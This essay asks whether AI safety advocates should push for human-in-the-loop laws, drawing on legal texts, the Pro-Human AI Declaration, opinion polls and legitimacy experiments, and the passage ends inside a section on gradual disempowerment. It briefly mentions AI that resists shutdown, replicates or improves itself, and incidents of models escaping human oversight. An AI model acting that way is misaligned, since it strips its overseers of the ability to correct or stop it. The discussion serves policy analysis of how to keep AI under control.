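# Should AI Safety Advocates Campaign for Human-in-the-Loop Mandates?

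## What is a human-in-the-loop mandate, and who is calling for one?

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law that requires a person to take part in decisions made with artificial intelligence (AI), to approve them, or to have the power to override them. Legislatures have passed several such laws for fairly ordinary uses of AI. California has one that covers firing workers, and the European Union has one that covers identifying people from their faces and other bodily features, though neither applies yet.

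Human-in-the-loop mandates now attract some AI safety advocates, the people and groups who press for measures against catastrophic harm, or loss of human control, from advanced AI. Polls show that the public broadly wants humans to keep the final say, and these advocates hope to turn that wish into laws that keep the most powerful systems under human command. Critics think such laws would mostly lead people to sign off on AI decisions without real review. They also expect companies to move automation to areas the laws don't cover, and they fear that a reassured public would stop pressing for work on the safety of the AI systems themselves.

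### In the loop and on the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which an automated system takes in information, chooses an action, acts, and takes in the result. A human is *in the loop* when the system's decision takes effect only after that person acts. On a factory line that fills and seals boxes automatically, for example, an inspector is in the loop if no box can leave the building until the inspector approves it. If the boxes leave without approval while the inspector watches and can stop the line, the inspector is *on the loop*.

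Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens when that person is removed. Without the person in the loop, no decision is made, whereas without the person on the loop, decisions continue but nobody corrects them. A few words in a specification can separate the two. Baum and Laux point to a widely used scale of automation on which, at level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but if the human falls asleep, the computer carries out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

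The terms "control" and "oversight" cause at least as much confusion. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as operational, meaning that people exercise it before or while a system runs, to keep it from failing. Oversight happens after the fact, or belongs to policy and management, and serves to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to prevent the next one. In their example of a factory line with human quality control, the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The inspector controls what leaves the factory if the system includes both the line and the inspector, but oversees the line if it is a system by itself, because the inspector then catches faults it has already made.

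Control in this sense does not always need a person at the moment of action. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set the limits beforehand. Oversight after the fact does little against irreversible harm, the kind AI safety advocates worry about most. Someone who asks for "human oversight" of advanced AI may therefore be asking for much less than they intend.

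### In the loop without overseeing anything

Baum and Laux argue that a person in the loop is often in no stronger a position than someone outside it, even though nothing happens without the person in the loop. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and who is placed to reduce its risks substantially by doing so. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is in the loop but isn't an overseer under this definition. Someone outside the process who has the training and authority to halt it may protect people better.

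Baum and Laux explain this partly by distinguishing two roles. A person whose click makes the process run is part of it and has an incentive to get the work done, while overseeing the process requires some distance from it. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux expect conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Where no one else is available to oversee the process, they recommend a second, independent layer of people who review the overall pattern of decisions, and designs that draw attention to disagreement between the person's judgment and an independent benchmark.

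There is also the matter of what the person in the loop gets to decide. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a device from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. They model the machine as a program that may pause to consult an oracle, and the oracle is the human. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the human's answer can change which outputs remain possible. The option of simply halting the machine does not count. Three arrangements follow:

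- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The input alone fixes the output, and the human can let it through or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the very end, and the human's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, possibly without any limit fixed in advance.

They give the example of a car's route planner, which can present one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

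By this measure, a manager who can only accept or reject a machine's recommendation to fire someone is a trivial monitor, even if the law requires the manager's approval. Baum and Laux would say the same manager is in the loop. The two descriptions are compatible, and together they show the limit of requiring only sign-off, which lets a person veto the machine's answer but gives them no part in forming it. Chiodo and colleagues still consider the power to halt the machine a crucial safety role. They object that European law treats "human in the loop" as a single arrangement when it covers several.

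### Five kinds of mandate

**A right to a human** entitles a person affected by a decision to deal with a human instead of an AI system, or to have a human review the case. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux report that lawyers widely read the clause as requiring a human in the decision chain. They object that its wording depends on whether a human was present, so someone who approves the system's output without scrutiny can satisfy it. Courts have broadened the clause somewhat. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a lender does not necessarily escape the rule by having an employee act on the score.

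**Human sign-off on each decision** is the duty of the organization that uses the system, whether or not the affected person complains. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is a recent example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 but later signed this one as part of a package of worker-protection laws (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), three lawyers at DLA Piper, explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If employers rely on one primarily, a human must "corroborate" the output. No other US state had such a ban when the lawyers wrote.

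How much this changes depends on what corroboration involves. A commentator's essay, SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon told US labor regulators that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon answered that supervisors could override the process. From July 1, 2027, California will go further by requiring human review before a decision takes effect, so the essay is not quite right to treat the law as Amazon's answer turned into statute. Its stronger objection is that the reviewer will check the machine's conclusion against the machine's own numbers. Legislators seem to have anticipated this. According to CNBC's coverage, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), the reviewer must use additional information, such as managers' evaluations,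 peer reviews and personnel files. The worker also gets written notice and a human contact who can explain the decision, so the statute includes a limited form of the right to a human.

**A duty to make AI systems that people can oversee effectively** falls mainly on the companies that build them. The model is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These are systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

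Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider builds these measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer (the organization using the system) to put in place, or does both.

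Paragraph 4 has most of the substance. It lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene while it runs, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

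Under Manheim and Homewood's definitions, items (d) and (e) are control, regardless of the article's title. But the first four paragraphs don't require anyone to approve anything. A system can comply even if thousands of its decisions take effect without anyone seeing them, as long as a person with the right tools could have intervened.

Paragraph 5 amounts to a sign-off mandate inside a design rule. It applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people, with the necessary training and authority, have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are the obvious users of such systems, so the waiver could exempt much of their use. An annotated edition of *Article 14*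 gives the postponed start dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

**A ban on delegating a particular decision** reserves that decision for people, however good machines become at making it. The standard example is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Such a ban suits rare, grave decisions, unlike a sign-off rule, which has to work thousands of times a day on routine cases. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) demands that no AI system be designed so that it can control weapons of mass destruction. Campaigners for human control of weapons have sought a comparable rule for conventional arms for over a decade.

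**Required human authority over the development of advanced AI** applies to the creation of a system rather than its use. Signatories to the same declaration want powerful systems to have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly, and they want independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might prove hard to control. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't fit a person deciding whether a company may train a system, because nothing is running yet. The closest concept in Baum and Laux is anticipatory involvement, in which people set limits in advance and revise them with experience. For example, a driver cannot intervene in an emergency stop that takes a fraction of a second, but somebody can set beforehand how readily the car brakes. Baum and Laux suggest that this approach may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and on too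 large a scale for anyone to monitor.

### Who asks for what

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is the most prominent attempt to build a movement around human control. It was convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, reports that about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in late January 2026. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them, and they did not know beforehand who else was coming. The organizers deliberately left out the AI industry. In 2017, by contrast, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the institute's earlier set of principles. Even the least popular position at the New Orleans meeting was approved by 94% of attendees.

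The institute published the result on March 4. Its announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), reports 33 principles under five themes, while AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. The numbers probably differ because one principle, on honesty about what systems can do, appears twice in the Future of Life Institute's conference edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

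*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has unusually broad support. By early December 2026 its site listed 313 organizations and more than 900 individuals. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, as well as groups that work on AI risk, such as ControlAI and PauseAI. Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck endorsed it, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. AFP noted that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

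The first theme, "Keeping Humans in Charge", has seven principles, and they ask for quite different things:

- *Human control is non-negotiable.* Humanity must remain in control, and humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI.
- *Meaningful human control.* People should have the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems.
- *No superintelligence race.* Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.
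- *Off-switch.* Human operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly.
- *No reckless architectures.* Nobody should design AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- *Independent oversight.* Highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious need review before development, by outsiders with real authority to prohibit and override.
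- *Capability honesty.* Companies must represent their systems' capabilities and limits accurately.

The demand for meaningful human control resembles Article 14. The off-switch and the pre-development review are mandates over advanced AI, the weapons clause bans delegation, and the superintelligence clause is a prohibition that requires no human in the loop. None of the seven requires a person to approve individual decisions, and the other four themes include neither that requirement nor a right to a human. The signatories commit only to "the spirit of" the principles, which helps explain how so many of them could sign.

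The push for case-by-case human sign-off has come from outside the AI safety movement. According to SmarterArticles, California's labor federation sponsored SB 947 out of concern that workers would lose their jobs because of an automated score. Unions and AI safety groups now appear on the same declaration, but they started with different concerns.

Other campaigns use the words "human control" to mean something else. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a pledge promoted by online video creators who claim a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The organizers' one demand is to "slow down AI" through international agreements, tracking of specialized chips and a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaign group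 Ekō is also collecting signatures, for *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), which opens with off-switches and calls for humans to "remain in control of the decisions that shape our lives". But the statement people sign is a general request that governments and companies protect human dignity, creativity and work, and hold AI companies accountable.

Advocates chose other terms when they wrote to legislators about an actual bill. On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals sent a letter to the US Senate, which was working on a framework for AI governance. They asked for mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, and they asked Congress to leave the states free to add stricter rules. They mentioned whistleblower protections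 and safety requirements for children's use of chatbots as further measures worth attention.

The list does not include human sign-off, a right to a human, or an off-switch. The signatories cited incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, but the remedy they proposed was closer inspection of the models. At least seven of the twenty organizations had also signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Another of the twenty is called Humans in Control. The omission shows that these groups put other requests first in the page and a half they sent to the Senate, but not that they oppose mandates. They described their requests as a minimum, and a regulator with power to set binding standards could include a shutdown requirement.

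### Slogan, principle and statute

"Human control" can thus be three different things to campaign for. As a slogan, it can attract people who want different things. Hardin reports that in polling on the declaration, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but someone who agrees might want a human at the insurance company, a treaty on chips, or nothing in particular. As a principle, it commits supporters to a general aim and lets them hold lawmakers to it, but leaves open how to achieve it. The declaration's first principle would permit a society to hand over many decisions to AI, so long as people had chosen to.

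A statute has to specify what the other two leave open: which decisions it covers, who must act, whether they must act before or after the decision takes effect, what they must know, and what happens to a company that ignores the rule. These details determine whether the law covers the firing of a warehouse worker or the training of a frontier model. The people who must comply can also bargain over them, and a campaign that wins support for the slogan may have little say in the result.

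AI safety advocates have to decide whether to campaign for a law that requires human involvement, and if so, for which of the five kinds. A campaign would use money, volunteers and influence with lawmakers that could instead go toward binding standards, independent audits or a slowdown, so the decision depends on which would do more to keep advanced AI under human control.

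## How strong is public demand for human decision-makers, and what would satisfy it?

Surveys from 2026 leave little doubt that most Americans want a person involved when AI helps decide something important. They tell us less about how much people would give up for that, or what they think the person should do. Researchers have studied both questions in experiments, and the results cast doubt on the idea that public demand will produce strong laws. In one experiment, people who read that an organization had hired someone to oversee its algorithm accepted about ten percentage points more error from the algorithm.

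### Support in the polls

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by phone between March 19 and 23. It asked who or what they would want to rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Of those surveyed, 81% preferred a combination of the AI and a human, 14% a human alone, and 3% the AI alone (margin of error ±3.3 points).

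Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed the result to a lack of trust in AI. He may be right, since only 21% of the same respondents thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. A simpler explanation is that the 81% who wanted both a human and AI may have wanted the most accurate reading they could get. Respondents heard that the AI beat the human, but not how well the two would do together, and it's reasonable to expect a second reader to catch something the first one missed. They also didn't hear that a second reader costs money and takes time. This explanation doesn't fit the 14% who wanted only a human, since they knowingly chose the less accurate reader.

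People are warier when the decision is about someone's prospects. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026, about hiring, loans, parole, college places and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide with no human supervising it. But many people wanted more than a human in the loop, since between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI in it at all. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and only 26% would accept that for parole.

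So the arrangement that a sign-off law permits, in which AI advises and a person decides, is a minority preference for hiring and parole. Many of those who want AI kept out altogether would presumably take a sign-off law over nothing. But some might see it as permission for something they oppose. (The Rutgers sample consists of online volunteers who match the population on age, race and similar traits, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than those from a random sample.)

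The survey closest to a mandate is Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It*. More than 70% of Americans wanted a right to interact with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. Support crossed party lines and included regular users of AI. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reports support of 73% for government, 74% for education and essential services, 76% for legal proceedings, 79% for medical and mental health care, and 79% for cases in which an AI "decides against you".

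*Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents favored a treaty against AI-powered weapons that can fire without a direct human command. Support was similar among Republicans (81%) and Democrats (82%) but lower among independents (66%). The University of Maryland program surveyed 2,509 people online between February 11 and 26.

The 79% is weak evidence, because the same survey found similar support for almost everything else on its list. A new federal agency for AI got 80%, a government test for programs that make significant decisions about people got 78%, and a treaty on large-scale AI programs got 77%. Respondents could favor or oppose each proposal, and the questions included no arguments against any of them. When Quinnipiac University asked whether the military should use AI to select targets, only 51% were opposed and 36% were in favor.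 The questions differ, since a commander could still have to approve a target that AI has selected, but anyone who quotes the 79% should probably quote the 51% too.

### What happens when the alternative changes

The Future of Life Institute, which convened the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, polled 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% of voters support "keeping humans in charge of AI", while 10% favor fast, lightly regulated development. The margin of error was 4.7 points.

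Voters chose between two long statements. Statement A described a future in which AI serves people instead of replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for the harm they cause. Statement B described a future in which AI progress moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

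Pairs like this can inflate support for any single part of the package. Someone who cares only about chatbots that befriend children will choose A, as will someone who cares only about monopolies, and both then count among the 80% who want humans in charge. Statement B has the opposite problem, because a voter who dislikes any one part of it has a reason to reject all of it. Statement A also mentions no downsides, such as slower medical research or a lead for China.

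The institute also asked about narrower pairs, which gives a rough check on the effect of bundling. Human control won by 77% to 11%, protection for children and relationships by 73% to 15%, corporate responsibility by 72% to 15%, and the prevention of monopolies by 69% to 16%. The package did better than each of these parts, as expected if bundling helps, but its lead over human control was only three points and could be chance. Human control is evidently popular by itself, but it remains untested against something else people want, because the alternative in that pair was to give AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale.

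A better design is to pair each option with the strongest objection to it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did this for most of its policy questions in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Every version got majority support, but the figure varied by up to 19 points depending on the question. Federal testing of the most capable models for national-security risks got the least support, at 59%. Mandatory safety standards got the most, at 78%, when the alternative was no regulation, but 66% when the alternative was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's.

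57% of voters preferred banning a local data center to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center whose AI had to meet safety and other standards. About a third of the ban's supporters apparently wanted rules and chose the ban because it was the only restrictive option. Support for human sign-off could shrink in the same way if voters could choose an independent audit or a right of appeal instead. None of the institute's forced choices included human sign-off, so the size of any drop is unknown.

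The same survey produced some of the highest figures for human control anywhere: 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, 84% want Congress to make sure the risk of losing control is addressed, and 82% don't want companies to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But for these three items, the institute dropped the forced choice and asked only whether people agreed. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, and nobody had to consider an objection. The off-switch question also didn't specify how the switch would work or what it would cost. A forced choice would probably yield a lower number, but still a comfortable majority, given the results for the other items.

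### Would people vote on it or pay for it?

A politician may ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if none of them will change their vote over it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. This is only weak evidence of salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes, because people can predict that AI will matter more in politics without caring much about it themselves. To measure salience, a pollster would have to ask people to rank control of AI against prices or health care, or to choose between candidates who differ on several issues at once.

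*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about what people would give up to have a human involved. It reports a conjoint experiment in which 2,143 people in the UK repeatedly chose between two versions of a system, with the features of each version varied at random. Researchers can infer from these choices how much each feature sways people, even if people couldn't say so themselves.

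The systems processed applications for work visas and for local parking permits. Every participant judged five pairs of visa systems. For parking, half the participants judged systems in which local officials had little discretion, and the other half judged systems in which they had a lot, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability that people chose a system.

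| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £1,000 (visas) or £100 (parking) instead of £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Nobody can find out how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

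Human involvement had little effect compared with cost and accuracy, and only its effect on visas is clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers tested some extreme changes that were likely to have large effects, such as making a visa cost a hundred times as much, or raising an algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99%, which cuts its errors to a twentieth. But smaller changes also mattered more than human involvement. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added between 4 and 8 points, and raising the cost of a parking permit from £10 to £50 subtracted 9 or 10.

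Horvath and colleagues had expected human involvement to make people more forgiving of a system's other faults, but found little sign of this. The exception was parking decisions that involved little discretion, where a £100 cost reduced the system's appeal by about seven points less if a person made most of the decision. This is the experiment's only hint that people will pay for a human, and it may well be a fluke because it is one result among dozens of combinations.

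Where officials had a lot of discretion, participants seemed to prefer that a person make only 25% of the decision. The effect is weak, but it suggests that some people trust officials' judgment less when officials have more discretion.

The appeal result matters more for choosing between mandates. Removing the right to appeal reduced support for a system two to twelve times as much as removing the human from the original decision. Participants weren't told who would hear the appeal, so this doesn't prove that they wanted a human to hear it, but it is consistent with the Johns Hopkins survey, in which 79% want a person when an AI decides against them. A law that lets people contest bad decisions may satisfy more of the demand than one that puts an official into every decision, because most decisions would go uncontested.

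The experiment took place in December 2019 and concerned visas and parking permits, where less is at stake than in decisions about parole or nuclear weapons. People may care much more about human involvement when the stakes are higher.

### A hired overseer goes a long way

Waldman and Martin did vary the stakes in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). They measured perceived legitimacy, which is how far people regard a decision as proper and accept it, whatever its accuracy. They wrote short scenarios about five government decisions: which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, which neighborhoods to patrol, which health services a patient gets, and which prisoners to parole. In each scenario, a computer program made the decision, and a review found the program was wrong in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of cases. The program used either data the agency had gathered for the purpose or data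 from people's online browsing.

Each scenario ended with one of three sentences about governance. The organization neither told citizens about the program nor oversaw it, or it notified citizens that a program made the decision, or it hired a professional to oversee the decision. The 294 raters saw 30 scenarios each, for a total of 8,820 ratings. They moved a slider between −100 and +100 to show how strongly they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate". Another 305 people rated similar scenarios in which a group of people made the decision. The averages were:

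- program with neither notice nor oversight: −26.39
- program with notice: −3.86
- program with a hired overseer: +8.94
- people without a program: −8.72

Notice alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference between the worst arrangement and the best. Recent polling also shows strong demand for notice. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72% of adults surveyed in late June said it was extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them about any use of AI in their care. In the same survey, 81% wanted to know if AI analyzes their medical scans, and 56% wanted to know even if it only schedules their appointments. Some people who tell pollsters they want a human decision-maker may be satisfied with being told that no human is involved.

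After accounting for the other features of the scenarios, Waldman and Martin found that the overseer raised legitimacy ratings by 11.08 points compared with notice alone, while every ten percentage points of extra error lowered them by 10.80. Raters would therefore find a program that has an overseer and is wrong 30% of the time about as legitimate as one that has only notice and is wrong 20% of the time.

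For parole, a human overseer added 18.98 points compared with notice. Every ten points of error took away 11.06, so the overseer made up for about 17 points of error. For potholes, the overseer added 2.34 points, which could be due to chance. Waldman and Martin had instead expected an overseer to help least with the most important decisions.

Simply announcing that somebody was in charge was enough to raise the raters' opinion of the system. The scenarios don't mention the overseer reviewing individual cases or having any power to change a decision. The raters already knew the error rate, and it was no lower with an overseer than without one. In the sample scenarios in the paper's appendix, the overseer is a "privacy professional", whose expertise is presumably in handling data, not in judging who is safe to release from prison. Raters may still have assumed that the overseer would fix the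 mistakes in future.

On average, an overseer makes up for ten points of error, but the amount varies widely with the error rate. Going from 10% to 20% error lowered a program's legitimacy by nearly 18 points, whereas going from 40% to 50% lowered it by about 6. At the low error rates parole boards should aim for, an overseer therefore makes up for only about six points of error.

The finding that an overseen program was rated above people working without a program also calls for caution, because raters judged people more harshly for the same faults. Ten extra points of error lowered the rating of human decision-makers by 14.84 points, and using browsing data lowered it by 22.76, compared with 8.33 for a program. A parole board that used proper files and made few mistakes would have been rated well above −8.72.

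Waldman and Martin also did not try to match their sample to the US population. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half of the raters were under 35, and most were men. Raters read thirty versions of the same few scenarios in about ten minutes, which draws attention to whichever sentence has changed. Outside a study, people usually learn about an algorithm's overseer from the fine print, if at all.

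### Companies get less credit for one

The same two researchers found no such benefit in corporate decisions. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, used the same slider for programs that choose online ads, suggest songs, remove videos, hire workers and decide insurance claims. Four of their surveys, with about 470 to 520 people each, compared forms of governance. Relative to notice, oversight by a hired professional left legitimacy about the same or slightly lower, with changes between −6.49 and +0.28 points.

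A right to appeal to a review board helped most reliably. It added 4.54 points over notice in one survey and 8.33 in another. It made no clear difference in the remaining two, but in those surveys some decisions rested partly on a person's race or on the day of the week. Using race lowered a program's score by around 40 points, and no procedure came close to offsetting that. The appeal helped most when people had lost out. Decisions with a bad outcome averaged −4.07 in a survey without any governance and +17.89 in one that offered an appeal, while good outcomes scored about the same in both.

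There are two possible reasons why an overseer would help a parole board but not an insurer. Martin and Waldman suggest that people may not see the weaker procedures as a real guarantee of fairness. People may also suspect that a professional paid by the company will side with it. But the two papers differ in several ways, including the decisions and the wording, so we can't tell which difference matters.

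The second result is mildly encouraging for AI safety advocates, because companies build the most advanced AI. If it also holds for those companies, a developer could not calm the public just by announcing that it had hired someone to watch its systems. But song suggestions are very different from frontier models, and neither paper covers anything that could cause a catastrophe.

### When people know what the human does

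Waldman and Martin told raters almost nothing about the overseer's work. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, described it in more detail. They recruited 1,598 Americans, also through Mechanical Turk, and asked them to rate the fairness of decisions about police patrols, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The scale ran from 1, very unfair, to 7, very fair. Each participant read about one of four procedures:

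- *High involvement*: an algorithm assesses the case, but a human always makes a separate analysis before deciding. Average rating: 5.20.
- *Human only*: a human analyzes the case and decides. Average rating: 4.89.
- *Low involvement*: a human has the final say, but usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes analyzes the case. Average rating: 4.84.
- *Machine only*: the algorithm decides and no human can override it. Average rating: 4.64.

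People rate a procedure lower when they know that the human usually follows the machine. It scored 0.36 points below high involvement, which is most of the 0.56-point gap between the best and worst procedures. So the public prefers real involvement to token involvement, partly because participants expected high involvement to give more accurate results. Expectations about accuracy did not explain their dislike of the machine deciding alone.

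However, people did not strongly dislike low involvement. Its rating was statistically indistinguishable from that of a human working without any algorithm, and all four procedures scored above the middle of the scale. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people are fairly open to delegating decisions to a machine as long as a human keeps some role. The exception was school admissions, where low involvement (4.86) scored clearly lower than a human admissions board (5.15). For police patrols, a human officer deciding alone (4.51) scored no better than the machine (4.50), which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think may reflect a loss of trust in the police after the murder of George Floyd.

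All four experiments predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the public has since become more hostile to AI. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Rutgers found that the share who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. This hostility might make people either less or more reassured by a hired overseer.

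A campaign for human involvement would start with broad public support, but the public is unlikely to make sure that the details of a law are enforced. Voters who hear only that a human oversees the system may be satisfied with very little human involvement. They demand more when they learn how often the human looks at the case, but an agency or company whose reviewers mostly follow the machine has little reason to tell them.

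## How could public demand help people keep control of advanced AI?

Most voters who want a person involved in parole or medical decisions are probably not thinking about how to keep advanced AI under control. Advocates can argue that a mandate would help with control because it slows the handover of decisions to AI, keeps institutions dependent on people, keeps soldiers and officials who can refuse orders in their roles, or wins allies for the small AI safety movement. Each of these four arguments could hold without the others, and they favor different laws.

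### Buying time

If a company has to pay a person to review every automated decision, automation saves it less money, so it automates less, or later. AI developers then sell less and have less to spend on the next model. A rule requiring someone's approval before a developer trains a more powerful system would slow development more directly. In both cases, safety researchers gain time before anyone depends on systems that nobody knows how to control. This helps only if the rules do slow AI and researchers use the time well.

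Many people who feared AI used to dismiss any attempt to slow it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused them of a double standard. They were willing to take on the enormous technical problem of making a superhuman machine safe, but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build one yet. The measures she counted as slowing down AI ranged from cutting general funding to halting one category of work until researchers are confident it is safe.

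To show that restraint is common, Grace listed valuable technologies that caution has held back, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Countries barely pursue human cloning even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Another example shows that restraint can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples make it plausible that rules can slow a valuable technology, although probably none of these technologies had as much money behind it as AI has now.

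It is harder to show that the time gained by a delay would be useful. Grace reports the view that safety research works best just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study similar systems. If so, an early delay would achieve little. Chip factories would also keep running during a delay, so progress could jump when it ended. Reckless developers might also catch up with careful ones, though Grace (2023) answered in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself might win such a race.

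Grace's general reply is that people who think about AI risk tend to treat every force as having either no effect or unlimited effect. They consider a rule worthless if it can't stop every dangerous project forever, even though a two-year delay might be valuable. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us when the delay should come. If safety work is most productive late in AI development, a human checkpoint should come late too, between one generation of the most advanced models and the next.

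Some developers now say they would welcome more time. The Decoder quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as saying it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) can keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed delays that would end when specific safety work was done. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would set limits on its models' capabilities and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. These delays would be voluntary, but a campaign could try to make them mandatory.

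### Keeping people necessary

The second argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose this reason to serve people, who may not be able to get their influence back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes how people could lose control as companies and governments keep replacing them with cheaper and better AI, without any AI rebellion or sudden leap in capability.

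About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies have to make what people want. If AI did most of the work, less of that money would reach households, and their preferences would have less influence on what companies make.

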